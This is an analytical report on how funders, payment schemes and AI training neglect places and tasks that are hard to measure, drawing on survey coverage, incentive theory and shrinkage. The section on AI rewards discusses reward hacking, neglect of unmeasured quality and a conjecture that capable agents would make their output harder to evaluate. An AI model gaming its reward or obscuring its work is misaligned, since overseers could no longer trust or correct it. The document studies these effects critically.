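# Optimizers that neglect the places where outcomes are hardest to measure

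## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Aid agencies, governments and health funders seldom directly observe the outcome they care about. They act on measurements of it, and the quality of those measurements differs from place to place. Suppose that in each of two districts of one country, 70 percent of people live in extreme poverty. Survey teams visited the first district last year, but fighting has kept them out of the second. A fund pays for cash grants in every district where estimated poverty is above 60 percent. The first district's estimate is 70 percent, so it gets the grants. For the second, the fund's statisticians use the average of the neighbouring districts that teams could reach, which is 50 percent. The second district gets nothing, although nobody at the fund intended this or broke a rule.

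The general claim is that when money, effort or training follows a measured outcome, the places and tasks that are measured poorly can lose out, even if the need there is greatest. An optimizer here is anything that moves resources, effort or behaviour toward a higher score, such as a funder, a payment scheme, an algorithm or the training of an AI system. Training pushes an AI system to raise a score called the reward signal, which is reliable for some tasks, such as writing code that an automatic test can check, and weak for others, such as giving advice whose value shows only years later.

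Badly measured places do not necessarily lose. Statisticians may borrow a figure from neighbouring districts that is too high. A cautious fund may reserve money for districts without data, and then the closed district could even gain. Evidence is needed to establish whether badly measured places lose in practice, and by how much.

### Four kinds of poor measurement

A place can have no data, like the closed district. It can have noisy data. If the true poverty rate in a district is 70 percent and the estimate rests on 30 randomly chosen households, chance alone will often put the estimate anywhere between about 54 and 86 percent. It can have outdated data, which were accurate when collected but are wrong now because a harvest failed or a front line moved. Or its results can be impossible to verify for payment. Even if a clinic has vaccinated 400 children and everyone in the village knows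 it, a funder that pays only for confirmed vaccinations will pay nothing if no auditor can travel there to check the register.

These problems need different remedies. More interviews reduce noise but don't help auditors check a clinic they cannot reach. A satellite image may provide an estimate for a district without data, but the estimate will have its own errors, and the image cannot confirm a vaccination.

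Fragile places often have several of these problems at once. *Innovative data solutions for fragile and conflict-affected settings* (Ali, Donnat Gonzalez Holguera and colleagues, 2026) describes how interviewers face danger, roads and telephone networks fail, and people who distrust the authorities refuse to answer or answer strategically. When many people are displaced, the lists statisticians sample from go out of date. In the Central African Republic, civil war led to the destruction or theft of records, computers and maps. Politics can also prevent data collection without any fighting. Lebanon has held no census since 1932 because a count of its religious communities would upset the balance of power among them.

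### Who optimizes what

Humanitarian agencies respond to wars, famines and disasters with budgets that fall short of the need, so they have to choose which places and households to help. They usually measure their success by the number of people in urgent need they reach. In development finance, institutions such as the World Bank provide loans and grants over several years, mostly to governments. Their staff judge projects against indicators agreed with the government beforehand. Past reviews by the World Bank Group's Independent Evaluation Group found that these indicators poorly capture the Bank's contribution to conflict-related outcomes, and that aims such as social cohesion or more inclusive institutions are hard to define and measure. In public health, ministries and their funders track coverage figures, such as the share of children who have received three doses of a vaccine. The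 optimizer may even be a single clinic manager whose income depends on the count.

Targeting means deciding which places or households receive aid. A targeting rule can include people who do not qualify or leave out people who do. Its exclusion error is the share of eligible people or places it leaves out. The closed district in the opening example is one such omission. Some programmes select whole areas, some ask a village committee to choose, and some score each household. All of them face a trade-off that Ali and colleagues describe. With a fixed budget, an agency cannot give the poor the money it spends on identifying them. Keeping administration cheap therefore means accepting some exclusion error, and the worry is that the errors fall mostly on the same places.

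Results-based funding pays a government, agency or clinic for verified results instead of for inputs such as salaries and drugs. It appeals to funders because they stop paying for services that exist only on paper. It also means that recipients are not paid for results that nobody can verify. Nigeria had a $500 million results-based health programme with its states, and officials tracked progress with the National Bureau of Statistics' *National Nutrition and Health Survey (NNHS) 2018* (2018). A household survey used this way cannot show improvement in areas that interviewers cannot enter.

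Almost all of these decisions rely on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Few poor households have payslips or tax records, so many programmes use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from traits such as roof type and assets. A newer method predicts consumption from mobile-phone records. Analysts train a model on households that have both phone records and reliable survey data, so that it learns how the calling patterns of poorer and richer people differ, and then apply it to every subscriber. The method is fast and cheap, but it still depends on a survey, and the phone records leave out people without a phone.

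In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation, known as Goodhart's law, its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If officials give grants to households with thatched roofs, for example, some families will put off replacing theirs with metal, and roofs will become a less accurate measure of poverty. In the opening example, no one manipulated anything, and the estimate for the surveyed district stayed accurate. Uneven measurability can therefore do harm without Goodhart's law, though the two can also occur together, as when a health worker drops an unpaid task to do more of a paid one.

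### Fragile countries and the age of their poverty data

Each year the World Bank publishes a list of fragile and conflict-affected situations, which are countries and territories with high institutional fragility or violent conflict. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025), the 39 economies then on the list had less than 15 percent of the world's population but an estimated 421 million people in extreme poverty, more than all other countries combined. Extreme poverty here means living on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices, adjusted for differences in purchasing power. Nearly 40 percent of people in the listed economies are below that threshold, compared with 6 percent in other developing and emerging economies. Acute food insecurity is even more concentrated, affecting about 18 percent of people in the listed economies and 1 percent in the others.

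The World Bank's *When poverty meets fragility* identifies 2024 as the first year in which most of the world's extremely poor people lived in countries on the list. It projects that 436 million of the world's 757 million extremely poor people will live in those countries in 2030. The share depends on which list is used. Ali and colleagues cite a broader count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 61 countries with high or extreme fragility have nearly three-quarters of the extreme poor.

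These figures come partly from models, because the surveys behind them are infrequent. Poverty estimates normally rely on surveys of household consumption, which low-income countries produce only every seven years, according to the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*. At that pace the latest survey is three and a half years old on average, plus the time it takes to process the answers. The seven-year figure covers low-income countries in general, and insecurity probably makes the gaps longer in fragile ones. Statisticians can estimate poverty between surveys by training a model on the last full survey and applying it to the answers from a short new questionnaire of 10 to 20 indicators. This works well in calm times, but after a conflict or a financial crisis, when a government most needs the estimate, a model trained on data from earlier years can be badly wrong.

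The World Bank (2026) revised its global poverty series in March 2026. The estimates run to 2024, and the numbers for 2025 and 2026 are nowcasts, which extend older data to the present. According to BusinessDay, the Bank warned in its 2024 poverty report that the lack of recent surveys from Ethiopia and Nigeria made its latest global figures less certain, above all for the poorest regions. Uncertainty about Nigeria matters a great deal to the global total, because the Bank's economists expect Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo together to have a quarter of the world's extremely poor people by 2030.

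### The surveys and the areas they leave out

The Demographic and Health Surveys are the main source of data on health, births and deaths in many poor countries. The American company ICF ran the programme from 1984, mostly with money from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and national statistical offices did the fieldwork. The surveys ask the same questions across countries, and researchers can use the data for free. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes them as an independent check on official records, which matters to anyone who pays a ministry by results.

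Nigeria's 2018 survey shows how dangerous areas can drop out of the data. For the National Population Commission's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2018* (2019), statisticians divided each state into urban and rural parts, drew 1,400 small areas called clusters from the 2006 census maps, and chose 30 households at random in each cluster. During fieldwork they dropped 11 clusters because law and order was breaking down: four in Zamfara, three in Sokoto, two in Katsina, and one each in Lagos and Borno.

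That is a loss of under 1 percent of clusters. But in Borno, the north-eastern state at the centre of the Boko Haram insurgency, the commission had also left out 11 of the 27 local government areas, and it warned that the results might not represent the entire state. Only one Borno cluster was lost during fieldwork, so most of the exclusion must have happened at the design stage, which a count of lost clusters does not cover. The exclusion is not visible in the sample size either, because interviewers spoke to 1,269 women in Borno, somewhat more than the average for a state.

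Users of the data can easily miss the warning. The catalogue entry for the World Bank's *Demographic and Health Survey 2018* (2019), from which many researchers obtain the data, lists geographic coverage as "National coverage" and does not mention the missing parts of Borno. It gives a household response rate of 99 percent, which is correct but is based on 41,668 selected households, almost exactly 30 for each of the 1,389 clusters that teams completed. Households in the abandoned clusters and the excluded areas do not count as non-responses because nobody tried to interview them.

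Five years later the gap had moved. The National Population Commission's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023–24* (2024) lost 20 of 1,400 clusters to insecurity, ten of them in Zamfara. Daily Trust reported that the commission excluded six local government areas in Borno, including Chibok and Marte. According to Abdullahi, an official said at the same press conference that results from neighbouring areas would also apply to the excluded ones. The fund in the opening example uses the same method. People in Marte are probably worse off than people in the areas that teams could reach, though no one has measured this. If they are, the neighbouring areas' results understate their need.

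In early 2025 the US government ended its support for the whole programme, part of wider cuts to foreign aid. In *Written evidence* to the British Parliament's International Development Committee, Abdel Ghany (2026) put the cancelled contract at about $237 million and said it had been due to run until 2029. The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including some already in progress for 25 countries. For several months researchers could not request data for new projects, and some shared copies privately because they feared the archive would vanish.

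The programme survived with $39 million from the Gates Foundation, granted in July 2025 for a period ending in June 2028, and another $4 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies. The money keeps the archive open and pays to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. ICF announced in January 2026 that the programme would continue. By May, 15 surveys were under way and six new datasets had come out within six months, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). However, training for national statisticians and research on survey methods have stopped, and the Gates Foundation has had little success attracting other donors. A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term arrangements in March 2027. As of August 2026, Abdel Ghany considered the programme's future after the emergency grant uncertain.

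The poorest countries have the most to lose. The surveys supplied 16 percent of the data on child deaths behind the United Nations' 2024 population estimates, but 57 percent for the least developed countries, according to John Wilmoth, director of the UN Population Division, who spoke at the meeting covered by PRB, an American population research organization. Mark Mather of PRB expects that if the programme breaks up into separate national efforts, better-resourced countries will continue and others will drop out.

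### Neglect and justified selectivity

A badly measured place may receive little aid for a good reason. Suppose that $100,000 reaches 1,000 households in the open district but only 400 in the closed one, because the agency must pay for armed escorts and loses goods to theft at checkpoints. A fund that wants to help as many equally poor households as it can will prefer the open district, even if it has a perfect survey of the closed one. This is justified selectivity, a defensible choice to spend where aid does more good. Neglect means that a place gets less than its need warrants without such a reason. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the fund would give the closed district more if it knew the truth about it. If so, poor measurement was reducing the district's aid.

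The higher cost of working behind the front line can justify giving that area a smaller share of the fund, but it seldom justifies giving it nothing. Once the fund has helped the poorest households in the open district, further money there goes to people who need it less, and at some point the next dollar does more good behind the front line, even with the cost of escorts. Many humanitarian workers would object to the calculation itself, because their principle of impartiality is to give aid according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases, however expensive they are to reach.

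A harder problem is that estimates of where aid works also come from measurement. If evaluators can document success only in calm places, aid to violent ones will look ineffective whether or not it is. The World Bank Group's evaluators found that operations in fragile settings need more resources and that extra money, staff and management attention can improve their performance, so a poor record there may reflect inadequate budgets as much as hopeless conditions. The Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative data from humanitarian settings because the absence of evidence becomes an excuse for inaction.

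Low aid per poor person in fragile countries is therefore not enough to show neglect, because justified selectivity could produce the same figure. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to compare places where aid costs about the same and works about as well, or find a case where the measurement changed but the need did not, and check whether the amount of aid changed.

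## Theory: when an optimizer moves away from what it measures badly

An optimizer can neglect a badly measured place or task because a payer offers too little reward for it, because estimates for it are too uncertain to stand out in a ranking, or because an agency left and stopped collecting the data that would have led it to return. Economists and statisticians have modeled all three mechanisms. Each can also favor what is badly measured, usually depending on a choice about the contract, the estimator or the budget.

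### Paying for results that are hard to measure

In the standard economic model, a principal pays an agent to do work but cannot watch the agent's effort. The principal sees only a result, which also depends on luck and measurement error. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended this model to agents with several tasks.

The case of a single task already matters for badly measured places. Suppose a health ministry pays a nurse a fixed salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of measured results. Measured results equal the nurse's effort plus a random error with variance s². A unit of effort is worth 1 to the ministry. Effort t costs the nurse ct²/2, so each further unit is harder than the last, and the nurse stops when the next unit costs as much as it pays, at t = b/c. A higher bonus buys more effort, but it also makes the nurse's income depend more on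 chance. A nurse who dislikes risk wants a higher salary in return, and in the model the extra amount is rb²s²/2, where r is the degree of risk aversion. The best bonus maximizes the value of the effort minus the cost of the effort and of the risk:

b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²s²/2

The maximum is at b = 1/(1 + rcs²). With r and c both equal to 1, the best bonus is 0.8 in a district where the noise s² is 0.25, and 0.2 in a district where it is 4. Effort equals the bonus when c is 1, so the nurse in the badly measured district makes a quarter of the extra effort, although the work is worth just as much there. A bonus of 0.2 is the best the ministry can do with such noisy results, but better measurement would raise both the bonus and the effort.

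A small change in the cost of effort can make it best to offer a district no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if even the first unit of effort is unpleasant, the principal must offer a sizeable bonus to get any effort, and the agent then bears a sizeable risk. If the cost of the next unit starts at 0.5 instead of zero, the best bonus in the district with noise of 0.25 is still 0.8, and it produces effort of 0.3 and a small net gain. In the district with noise of 4, any bonus large enough to produce effort costs at least 0.5 in risk, while the effort is worth at most 0.125 after subtracting its own cost, so the ministry does best to offer no bonus there.

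Holmstrom and Milgrom were mainly interested in what happens when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The bonus encourages the teacher to work harder, but it also draws time away from things the test does not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The best bonus therefore depends on how the measured and unmeasured tasks interact. Suppose each task is worth 1 per unit of effort, noise on the measured task is 0.25, and the teacher does some of both without a bonus. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best bonus is 0.8, as before. If a unit of effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, by half as much as it does for further effort on the same task, the best bonus falls to about 0.42. If it makes further effort on the other easier by the same amount,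 because preparing one kind of lesson helps with the other, the best bonus rises to about 1.26.

In the extreme case, the agent doesn't care how their working time is divided between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a contractor renovating a house, where the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the attention to detail. Any bonus for speed, however small, then moves all of the contractor's attention to speed, and the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This result requires that the job be worth nothing without the unmeasured part. It also requires that the contractor will do some work without a bonus, because otherwise a fixed price would buy nothing.

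The multitask model thus largely describes how a careful principal avoids neglect. Unmeasured tasks suffer when the principal pays a strong bonus for measured ones anyway, perhaps because it has forgotten the others or has to show results to its own funders. Researchers have since tested this prediction in clinics paid by results.

The problem can arise without noise or risk aversion. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective generally fail to produce the best effort, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. How well the best such contract works depends on the relationship between the measure and the objective. Suppose a nurse who earns a bonus for each vaccinated child can reach 40 children a day near the clinic or 10 in a remote village. If an unvaccinated child in the village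 is six times as likely to die of measles, a day there prevents 50% more deaths but pays only a quarter as much. The register is exact in both places, so more auditing would not help. The funder would have to pay more for each child vaccinated in the village.

### Ranking places on noisy estimates

A fund can neglect badly measured places even if nobody responds to incentives. Suppose the true poverty rates of a country's districts follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a fund helps every district with an estimated rate above 50 percent. About 16 percent of districts have a true rate above 50 percent. Need is the same in both halves of the country, but the survey has a standard error of 3 points in one half and 15 points in the other.

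If the fund uses the raw survey estimates, the badly measured half of the districts gets too much. Survey error makes the estimates there vary far more than the true rates, so 29 percent of the estimates are above 50 percent, even though most of those districts have true rates below that.

Statisticians usually correct for this problem with shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward the average, more strongly where the data are noisier. In this example, the shrunk estimate keeps 92 percent of a well-measured district's distance from the average but only 31 percent of a badly measured one's. If surveys put two districts at 65 percent, the well-measured one moves to 63 and gets aid, while the badly measured one moves to 48 and gets nothing. A badly measured district needs a raw estimate of at least 72.5 percent to qualify.

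| | Error 3, raw | Error 3, shrunk | Error 15, raw | Error 15, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of districts chosen | 17% | 15% | 29% | 4% |
| Share of truly qualifying districts that get aid | 85% | 79% | 63% | 14% |
| Share of chosen districts that truly qualify | 80% | 85% | 35% | 60% |

Shrinkage thus reverses the skew. It makes the fund's choices more accurate, since 60 percent of the badly measured districts it picks now qualify, up from 35 percent. But the exclusion error is 86 percent in the badly measured half of the country, against 21 percent in the other half. If a district has no data at all, its estimate shrinks all the way to 40, and the fund never picks it, however poor it is.

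Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, worked out this model and applied it to radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Officials had measured 5,677 homes in 277 counties of the eastern United States, with as many as 261 homes in one county and none in three. Gelman and Price assumed that a county's true radon level was unrelated to the number of homes sampled, and asked which counties would appear on a map of the top tenth. By their formulas, a county with one measured home has about a 20 percent chance of appearing on a map of raw averages and about a 2 percent chance on a map of shrunk averages.

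They also looked for a ranking without this skew. One solution is to draw a random value for each county from the range that its data allow, and to highlight the counties with the highest draws. On average, a county's chance of selection then does not depend on how many homes officials measured. A fund that chose districts this way would give aid to about 16 percent of the badly measured ones, which is the correct share, but only about three in ten of those chosen would qualify. As long as the surveys remain this poor, the fund has to choose between treating the badly measured districts fairly as a group and picking the right ones among them.

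Ranking districts by shrunk estimates is a reasonable way to find the poorest ones with the available data, as long as measurement noise is unrelated to poverty. In fragile countries the two probably are related, because the fighting that keeps interviewers out also makes people poorer. Suppose the badly measured districts have a mean poverty rate of 50 percent instead of 40, so that half of them qualify. Shrinking their estimates toward 40 would select only about 11 percent of them, while shrinking toward their own average of 50 would select half.

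Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found this kind of relationship in American data on economic mobility, which measure how well children from poor families in each neighbourhood do as adults. Neighbourhoods with high mobility tend to have fewer poor children, so their estimates are noisier. Standard shrinkage pulls these estimates toward a common average that is too low for those neighbourhoods. For a few of the 15 measures Chen examined, choosing neighbourhoods by standard shrunk estimates gave worse results than choosing by raw ones. For the measure that a Seattle housing programme had used, the problem was mild and standard shrinkage still did better than raw estimates.

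Chen's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average of places with similar precision. In simulations, this captured over 90 percent of the possible gain in accuracy, against about 70 percent on average for the standard method. *Assumption-Lean Shrinkage and Model Averaging for Spatial Parameters* (2026) gives a way to compare or combine several shrinkage methods on the same noisy data. Both approaches need estimates from the noisy places, even if those estimates are imprecise. If interviewers have never entered a group of districts, nobody can calculate that group's average. Researchers can use surveys to check whether real wealth maps shrink estimates for poor places toward the average.

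### Learning only where one acts

An agency often finds out how well aid works in a place only by working there. Suppose a charity runs a one-year pilot in many districts, and the programme helps 50 households per $10,000 in all of them. The charity closes the programme wherever the pilot estimate is below 45. If the pilots have a standard error of 5 households, the charity closes 16 percent of the programmes by chance. If the standard error is 20, it closes 40 percent. The pilot estimates for the closed programmes average 42 households in the well-measured districts and 31 in the badly measured ones. The charity collects no more data in the districts where it closed the programme, so it never learns that the true figure was 50. Where a pilot overestimated the benefit, the programme continues and later results correct the error.

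Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. They argued that people and organizations may seem averse to risk and change simply because they learn in this way. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners who keep sampling options that look inferior, but take smaller samples of them.

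In a related problem that computer scientists call selective labels, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in 2017 using bail decisions, an example that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can see whether that person would have returned for trial. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that diagnostic testing depends on clinicians' judgment and available resources as well as the patient. A hospital with few tests will therefore confirm few cases, and a model trained on its records may underestimate how many patients are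 sick.

Retraining on such data can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom succeed. Retraining on these successes pushes the model to the most confident setting available, and its data cannot show whether the rejected applicants would also have succeeded. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a policy can appear to treat two groups equally by accepting people with similar outcomes from each, even if the groups as a whole differ. Similarly, a fund that reports results only from districts where it works could look equally successful in stable and violent regions because it chose the safest districts in both.

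The remedy is to put some effort into reducing the uncertainty. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts and sees only the payout of the machine just played. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* describes several rules for balancing exploration (trying uncertain options) against exploitation (choosing the option that looks best so far). The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to each estimate that grows with its uncertainty. Suppose a fund expects to help 50 households per $10,000 in an open district, with a standard error of 3, and 40 in a closed one, with a standard error of 15. A bonus of one standard error gives 53 for the open district and 55 for the closed one, so the fund chooses the closed district despite its lower estimate. Another rule, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from each district's range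 of uncertainty, much as Gelman and Price do for their maps, and picks the district with the higher value. Under this rule, the fund would choose the closed district about a quarter of the time.

Greece used such a system, called Eva, at its borders in the summer of 2020, when it could test only some arriving travellers for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how Eva used travellers' country, region, age and sex, along with recent test results, to decide whom to test. According to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), Eva also assigned tests to types of traveller about whom officials had little data, to avoid blind spots. It found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have. Conditions in Greece were favourable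 for this because every traveller had to pass a checkpoint and test results were quick and clear.

Exploration is worthwhile only if the fund can learn from it and has time to use what it learns. Suppose the open district reliably yields 50 households per $10,000, and the closed one yields either 20 or 70 with equal probability. The closed district averages 45, so a fund with a one-year budget will prefer the open one. A fund with two years can try the closed district first, then stay if it yields 70 or move to the open district if it yields 20. It expects 45 households in the first year and 60 in the second, the average of 70 and 50. The total is 105, compared with 100 from spending both years in the open district. But if no monitor can reach the closed district even after the aid has arrived, the fund learns nothing from the first year and has no reason to start there.

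The exploration must also reach places the optimizer has rejected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) makes this point about AI systems in which a fast component decides which actions a slower one may carry out. Randomizing among the approved actions does not help, because the system still never observes the outcomes of the rejected ones. The paper proposes auditing rejected actions at a fixed rate, regardless of their scores. An aid agency could do the equivalent by visiting a random sample of the districts it has turned down, including those with the worst estimates.

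### AI rewards that leave out part of the goal

Training an AI system on a reward signal resembles paying a worker by results, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies the principal-agent model to it. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that draw on the same limited resources, but the reward includes only some of them. For example, a system that schedules a clinic's staff and earns reward only for vaccinations gains by taking hours from the treatment of sick children, as long as an extra hour yields more vaccinations. The paper derives conditions under which endless optimization of such a reward leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. The outcome improves if the person can revise the reward along the way. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) places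 this work on underspecified rewards in the same family of models as Holmstrom and Milgrom's.

How much this matters in practice depends on how capable the system is and whether anyone can correct the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted, have been benign, and that designers could typically fix the objective. They consider it unclear whether the worst scenarios in the earlier literature, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid. Their proofs concern a fixed objective that judges a system only by outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing this objective causes a catastrophe, while one with suitably limited abilities does valuable work.

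In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make the broader claim that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluators don't cover. In their model, the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. It is guided partly by the reward and partly by the designer's real goals, to the extent that it has absorbed them. The alignment gap, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the reward, and one minus the gap is the weight on the designer's goals. A measured dimension therefore counts for the gap times its weight in the reward, plus one minus the gap times its weight in the designer's goals. An unmeasured dimension counts only for the second term.

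Suppose two dimensions are equally important, evaluators measure only one of them, and the alignment gap is 0.8. Quality in each dimension equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward weight equals the true weight of 1. The measured dimension then has an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the unmeasured one has a weight of 0.2. With square-root production, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 and 0.04, so about 96 percent goes to the measured dimension and 4 percent to the other. Total value is about 17 percent lower than with an even split, which would be best. The loss is much smaller than the imbalance in effort because the first few units of effort on the neglected dimension add the most quality.

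Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as AI agents get more tools. Each new tool can interact with all the existing ones, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If evaluation budgets grow more slowly than that, the measured share of quality falls toward zero. This much follows from their assumptions. They then conclude that distortion must keep rising as the measured share falls, citing their first proposition. But that proposition shows only that there is some distortion whenever part of quality goes unmeasured, not that distortion increases as less is measured.

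In the worked example the conclusion fails. Keep the alignment gap at 0.8 and every true weight at 1, and let the measured share shrink:

| Share of dimensions measured | Value lost if each measured dimension keeps a reward weight of 1 | Value lost if the total reward weight stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 17% | 22% |
| 1 in 6 | 25% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 24% | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 96% |

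If each measured dimension has a constant reward weight, the loss is largest when evaluators measure one dimension in six, and it almost vanishes as that fraction gets much smaller. When they measure only one of 1,000 dimensions, the agent spends about 2.4 percent of its effort on that dimension instead of the ideal 0.1 percent. It divides the rest equally among the other 999, which is nearly the best division.

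The claim does hold if the total reward weight stays fixed, so that the weight on each measured dimension grows as fewer are measured. If only one dimension in 1,000 is measured, it has a reward weight of 1,000, and the agent puts nearly all its effort into it. Wang and Huang require only that reward weights be positive, not that their total be fixed, but a fixed total could still be realistic. They describe the alignment gap as the degree to which the reward drives behaviour. If training makes a system pursue its score just as strongly when the score covers less, a narrower score puts more pressure on what it covers. But if developers add tools and leave the existing tests and rewards unchanged, the constant weights in the middle column seem more realistic.

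A separate problem is Wang and Huang's claim that a single overall score is the worst case because it compresses all of quality into one number. But an agent that maximizes a score equal to the true total value will divide its effort perfectly. A single score directs effort well if it responds to every dimension in the right proportion. A country's child death rate, for example, is one figure, but clean water, vaccination and good diagnosis all lower it. It is a weak basis for payment because it is noisy and slow to change.

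Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a measured dimension can also improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They expect this to reduce the neglect but not eliminate it. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into making its output harder to evaluate. Researchers can test the basic prediction of neglect by training systems on rewards that cover only some tasks and measuring performance on the rest.

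### When theory predicts no neglect

Complementary tasks are the most favourable case. In the teacher example, the best bonus rose to 1.26 when effort on the measured task made the unmeasured one easier, and paying for measured results then increased both kinds of work. A vaccination bonus could likewise increase examinations of sick children if nurses do both during the same visits, but it would reduce them if every examination meant fewer vaccinations that day.

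If tasks compete, the employer can give them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two workers divide many tasks, it is best to give one worker the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and the other the hard-to-measure tasks and weak incentives. For example, a ministry could pay a vaccination team by results and keep general clinic staff on salaries. This doesn't work if the measured and unmeasured parts belong to the same act, like the speed and care with which a nurse gives an injection.

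A reserved budget has a similar effect for places. Suppose the fund in the ranking example sets money aside to help the poorest-looking 16 percent of the badly measured districts. Since the surveys in these districts all have the same error, shrinkage doesn't change their order, and raw and shrunk estimates pick the same districts. But the fund's choices are less accurate. About 43 percent of the badly measured districts it picks would truly have a poverty rate above 50 percent, compared with 82 percent if it picked the poorest-looking 16 percent of the well-measured ones. The average true poverty rate would be about 48 percent in the badly measured districts it picks and 55 percent in the well-measured ones.

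Agents who care about the outcome need less steering. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who fully shares the employer's goal achieves the best possible result with no bonus. In Wang and Huang's two-dimensional example, reducing the alignment gap from 0.8 to 0.2 changes the split of effort from 96/4 to about 61/39 and cuts the loss from 17 percent to 0.6 percent. But caring about the outcome doesn't make up for poor data. The fund that ranks districts on shrunk estimates will still miss most of the poor districts that its surveys measure badly, even if it cares only about poverty.

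## Records of where aid money goes and where agencies work

Spending records can show whether aid reaches the poorest places, but they are much weaker evidence of why it doesn't, because places that are hard to measure also tend to be remote, dangerous or politically weak. The most detailed records are of World Bank projects. AidData, a research group at William & Mary in Virginia, mapped those approved from 1995 to 2014, which cover 61,243 locations and $630 billion in commitments.

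### World Bank projects within countries

*Why Does Aid Not Target the Poorest?* (Briggs 2021) divides every country that received Bank aid into grid cells about 55 km wide at the equator. Consistent poverty figures don't exist for areas this small, so Briggs used the brightness of lights at night, which on average is higher in richer places. The main analysis covers 1995 to 2005 and compares cells within the same country and year. About 2 percent of cells got a new project in a given year. When two cells had the same population but one was twice as bright, the brighter cell had about a third higher odds of getting a project and, if both got one, received about 18 percent more money. Capital cities explain only part of this pattern, which appears in nearly every year and region and is strongest in sub-Saharan Africa.

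Briggs's earlier African studies reached similar results. *Poor targeting* (Briggs 2018) divided the continent into roughly 10,500 cells and added African Development Bank projects. Quartz reported that aid went to the wealthier areas (*Development aid in Africa is flowing to the rich in urban areas*). Two other studies used household surveys, so their results don't depend on night lights. *Does Foreign Aid Target the Poorest?* (Briggs 2017) found that the two banks' aid went disproportionately to regions with more of the richest people and did not favour regions with more of the poorest. *Leaving No One Behind?* (Briggs 2018) covered nearly all donors in Nigeria, Senegal and Uganda and found that they placed new projects closer to richer people.

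The result depends partly on how a researcher defines need. A crowded region can have more poor people than a sparsely populated one even if its poverty rate is lower. Brookings' *How effective is the World Bank at targeting sub-national poverty in Africa?* reports that the Bank directed its aid in Kenya to regions with many poor people but avoided those with the highest poverty rates. On an index that combines the two measures, the Bank favoured poorer regions in only 5 of 24 African countries.

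These comparisons don't show whether the money is badly placed, since aid might do more good in richer areas. *The economic efficiency of aid targeting* (BenYishay, DiLorenzo and Dolan, 2022) therefore examines what happens when the budget shrinks. Suppose a donor wants two districts to end up with equally good services, and one starts $10 million behind. With $30 million to spend, the donor gives the worse-off district $20 million and the other $10 million. With $16 million, it gives them $13 million and $3 million, so the worse-off district's share rises from 67 to 81 percent. If the Bank directs money to need in this way, a cut should raise the share of its aid that goes to the worst-off districts.

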